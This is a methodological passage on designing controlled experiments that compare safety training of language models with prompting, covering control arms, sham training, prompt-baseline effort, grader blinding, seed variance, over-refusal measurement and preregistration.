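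*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting model tests, initially covering dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should state which safeguards were active, how they prompted the model and how they graded its answers. They should also report results under other conditions, such as different levels of safeguards. A developer who ran no such tests can still get full credit by explaining why, so a report can fully meet the standard without separating the effect of training from that of a prompt.

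### Which arms each claim needs

The standard below is this reference's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Its main rule is that a study's claim determines which experimental arms it needs. In the table, p* is the best prompt found by search, w_s is the model after sham training, and w₋ is the model after training with one step left out.

| Claim | Arms it needs | Effect to report |
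|---|---|---|
| "The product is safer" | The old and new systems as users get them, each with its own prompt, settings and filters | The difference between the two systems |
| "Training adds to prompting" | The untrained and trained models, both with the instruction | Y(w₀, p₁) − Y(w₁, p₁) |
| "Training beats prompting" | The untrained model with a tuned prompt, and the trained model without it | Y(w₀, p*) − Y(w₁, p₀) |
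| "This content matters" | The same starting model after sham training, after real training, and after neither | Y(w_s, p) − Y(w₁, p) |
| "This step matters" | The same starting model after the full method and after the method without that step | Y(w₋, p) − Y(w₁, p) |

In the hypothetical case, the developer has tested all four combinations of training and instruction. Those arms can support the claim that training adds to this instruction. They can also support the claim that training beats prompting, if someone made a serious effort to find a good instruction. The case has no sham or dismantling arm, so it doesn't support the last two claims.

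Training can add to the effect of prompting even if it is less effective on its own. If the trained model scored 8% without the instruction and 3% with it, training would lower the instruction-only score of 6% by three points, but training alone would still do worse than the instruction alone.

A developer who claims only that its product is safer needs no separate test of the training, because users only ever use the whole system. The developer does need to test the product itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that the study had set in advance. The third, which splits a task into pieces and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that push a model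 to agree with the user, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A score for the whole system is not enough when someone wants to change one part of it, as an operator does when rewriting the prompt.

### What if sham training costs too much?

For the largest models, an extra run of sham training for comparison may not be feasible. Without one, a developer can still make the two claims about prompting if it has kept a copy of the weights from just before the safety training, but it should leave out the claim about content.

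The comparison is harder when a developer mixes safety examples into one long run with everything else. The developer then has no copy of the model from just before safety training, so even the comparison model without it requires a separate run. The best substitute is probably to train smaller models with and without the safety examples, at two or three sizes. If the effect is similar at each size, it's reasonable to expect a similar effect in the large model, but not certain, since the smallest model in the midtraining stress test didn't respond to the training at all.

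A sham that is easy to build can also be useless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning can make models less safe, tried control arms that trained on refusals instead of answers. Refusing everything earns a good score on every safety measure in the study, so these arms couldn't test its hypothesis. Their training data was also far less varied than the data they were supposed to match. One arm had a single refusal text and another had 154, compared with 1,000 different answers. The paper suggests generating a varied refusal for every example, or mixing in ordinary helpful answers. In a study of safety training, a sham should match the variety of the real training data as well as its length and format.

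### Tuning the prompt as hard as the training

A comparison between training and prompting is fair only if the researchers put comparable effort into both. "Comparable effort" is vague, but hours spent and versions tried are easy to count. If a team trained 20 versions of a model and kept the best, the prompt writer should get at least 20 attempts. The prompt writer should also see the training examples, because a prompt with a few good examples can work much better than an instruction alone.

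Both kinds of tuning should use requests that are not in the final test. NAAIMES calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 1,000 requests, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final test, too few to detect a small difference between training and a good prompt. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, so researchers studying safety training should first work out how many requests the final test needs, set those aside, and tune on the rest.

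NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it, and its effect. For a prompt baseline, this log is the main evidence that someone tried to improve the prompt.

A claim that training beat prompting should specify the prompt search, for example "training beat the best of 200 prompts", because a better prompt could always be found later. *p1* (2026) surveys programs that search for prompts automatically, some by evolutionary methods and others by training a second model to write them. A better training method could also be found, since nobody has tried them all.

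The log of prompt attempts can show whether it was reasonable to stop searching. Suppose the best prompt so far gives 11% harmful responses on the tuning requests after 10 attempts, 6.5% after 100 and 6% after 200. Another hundred attempts of the same kind would probably gain little. If the rate is still falling quickly when the search ends, the baseline is too weak to support the claim. Publishing the best prompt lets others try to beat it if they have access to the untrained model.

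According to *p1*, it is still an open question how well optimised prompts work outside the setting they were optimised in. A tuned prompt may therefore need the same tests as a trained model, in settings far from the one used for tuning.

### Freezing the test and hiding the labels

Before the final test, researchers should fix the requests, decoding settings, length limit, filters, grader and number of attempts, and use the same ones in every arm. If the claim is about the product, however, each system should keep its own settings and filters. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, illustrates part of this well. Its developers fixed 3,867 basic requests and 7,300 attack variants before testing anything, and used all 11,167 cases and the same grader for every model. They also disclose two weaknesses. Nobody checked the grader's labels against human judgements, and the grader, GLM-5.2,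 was one of the models under test.

A study's conclusion can depend on the grader, so a researcher who picks the grader after seeing the results from both options can often determine the conclusion. Gringras calculated that replacing the AI judge with a simple program that detects refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

AI graders also need blinding, because they react to labels. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that mislabeling which model wrote a text shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that the labels "self" and "other" moved scores even when no model was named. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that even filenames have a small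 effect, which suggests scrambling all such information before grading.

Hiding the labels doesn't always remove a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions without being told who wrote them, and favoured their own model's answers by an average of 1.24 places. Revealing the names reduced this preference by less than a tenth of a place, so the judges were presumably responding to something in the text itself.

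A grader's bias toward output from its own model family partly cancels out in a study of safety training, where both arms usually start from the same model. It may not cancel if the safety examples came from the grader's family, because the trained model may have learned that family's style. The grader should come from a family that supplied none of the training data.

### Side effects, unseen requests and repeated runs

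A study should score every arm on over-refusal and on at least one measure of general ability. It should measure over-refusal as carefully as harm, and possibly with more runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three matched recipes, using two random seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for harmful responses and 8 points for over-refusal on XSTest. With one run per arm, a five-point rise in over-refusal on that test could easily be chance.

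*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its researchers happened to train and test the same configuration twice. After an attack on the model's safety training, one run refused 20% of harmful requests and the other refused 40%. The test had only ten requests, so the runs differed by two responses, and the researchers say the first changes they would make are a larger test and more seeds. Runs can also differ in which attacks succeed, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) states. Researchers should therefore publish the results of every run, not only the average, and include the result for each request if they can.

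The final test should include requests that come from a different source than the training data and that neither the training team nor the prompt writer has seen. It is safest if someone else holds these requests. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help with safety training, but the same arrangement would work for harmful requests.

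### Stating the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although NAAIMES regards it as best practice. Templates are available. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a step-by-step protocol that is especially useful for small and medium-sized teams. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for the model version, the date of access and the full text of every prompt, including system messages.

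For the hypothetical case, a plan could be as short as this:

- Claim: training adds to prompting.
- Arms: the untrained and trained models with the tuned instruction. Both models also run without it, to check that the test can detect a difference.
- Test: 1,500 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests that nobody has used for tuning, with one response to each at temperature 0.7.
- Main result: the difference in harmful responses between the two arms with the instruction, compared request by request, with a 95% interval.
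- Unfinished responses: these count as harmful.
- Decision: the claim holds if the whole interval is above zero and over-refusal rises by no more than two points.

The last two lines matter most because, without them, a researcher with a disappointing result could reclassify the unfinished responses as safe, or decide afterwards that a five-point rise in over-refusal was acceptable.

A study can change its registered plan as long as readers can see the change. Gringras registered questions meant to measure sycophancy, then realised that they didn't measure any safety property. The study added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum to the plan and kept the original questions as a control.

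Companies that want to keep their prompts and training data secret can still publish the rates for each arm, the intervals and the number of requests. But outsiders then can't judge whether the prompt baseline was a serious attempt. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details would be dangerous to publish, the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The same third party could read the baseline prompt, the tuning log and the sham data, and confirm that the developer wrote the plan before the test.

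Secrecy also explains only part of what is missing today. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as temperature or the limit on response length. A temperature setting seems unlikely to be a trade secret. Yet where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers gave none of these settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

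### A minimum version and a full one

A small team can't do all of this, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices such a team should prioritize. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives reason to doubt partial versions of a standard, because its guidelines depend on each other and strength in one doesn't make up for a gap in another. This warning is fair, so the minimum version below supports fewer claims than the full one, rather than the same claims with weaker evidence.

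| | Minimum | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Small studies of one trained model | Claims that support a decision to deploy |
| Arms | Untrained and trained models, each with and without the tuned instruction | The same, plus the deployed systems, and sham or dismantling arms for claims about content or steps |
| Training runs | One | One for a claim about a particular model; at least five per arm for a claim about a method, on smaller models if necessary |
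| Prompt baseline | At least ten versions, or as many as the team tried for training if that is more | An independent writer, effort matched to the training, and results for several wordings |
| Test | Unseen harmful and harmless requests, and one test of ability | The same, plus other kinds of harm, tool use where relevant, and requests that an outsider holds |
| Grading | One blinded AI grader, with people checking 200 responses | Two blinded graders from different model families, with a larger human check in every arm |
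| Plan | A dated public page | A registered plan, with an independent check that the developer followed it |

With 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the four arms of the minimum version produce 6,000 responses, plus those from the test of ability. If the team has the starting weights, it needs no extra training. The result can support the claim that this training added to what this prompt achieved, but not a general claim about the training method. The study may also be too small to show that training beats a good prompt by a point or two.

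If a team can add only one comparison to its usual study, it should test the untrained model with the instruction. No other comparison is as easy to add and as likely to change the conclusion.

### Applying the table to published studies

Of the studies already discussed, the arms in the Grok 4 Fast card support a claim about its instruction, the arms in the midtraining stress test support a claim about content, and the arms in *Teaching Claude Why* support a claim about steps. In three other papers, a reader could easily take a result for a broader claim than the arms support.

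*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests POET, a change to a common training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and POET makes the training concentrate on how each response begins. For a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, the share of safe responses was 45.2% with ordinary DPO and 82.1% with POET. This very large difference supports the claim that the change in training matters, but it doesn't show whether POET works better than an instruction in the prompt. The safety experiment also measures only safe responses to harmful requests. The paper should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially since it attributes the gain to the opening words, where a model either refuses or complies.

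*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the damage that safety training can do to a model's general abilities. One of its comparison arms adds 10,000 ordinary examples to the 10,000 safety examples. The researchers wanted to know whether their method preserves abilities better than simply mixing in ordinary data, and this arm can test that. It isn't a sham arm, because it still includes all the safety training, so it can't isolate the effect of the safety content. Adding an arm trained only on the ordinary examples would provide a sham and allow a claim about content.

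The third paper, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), has no training arm. It tests a prompt addition about whether there is enough evidence to answer a medical question. The researchers chose their main comparison in advance, included one neutral control prompt and one matched in format, and measured how much diagnostic accuracy each model lost. These controls can support a claim that the instruction's content matters, beyond the effect of extra text or a particular layout. Studies of safety training could use the same controls for their prompt baselines, since an instruction may work partly through its format. But the size of the safety gain depended on the judge, so even a well-controlled prompt baseline needs more than one judge.
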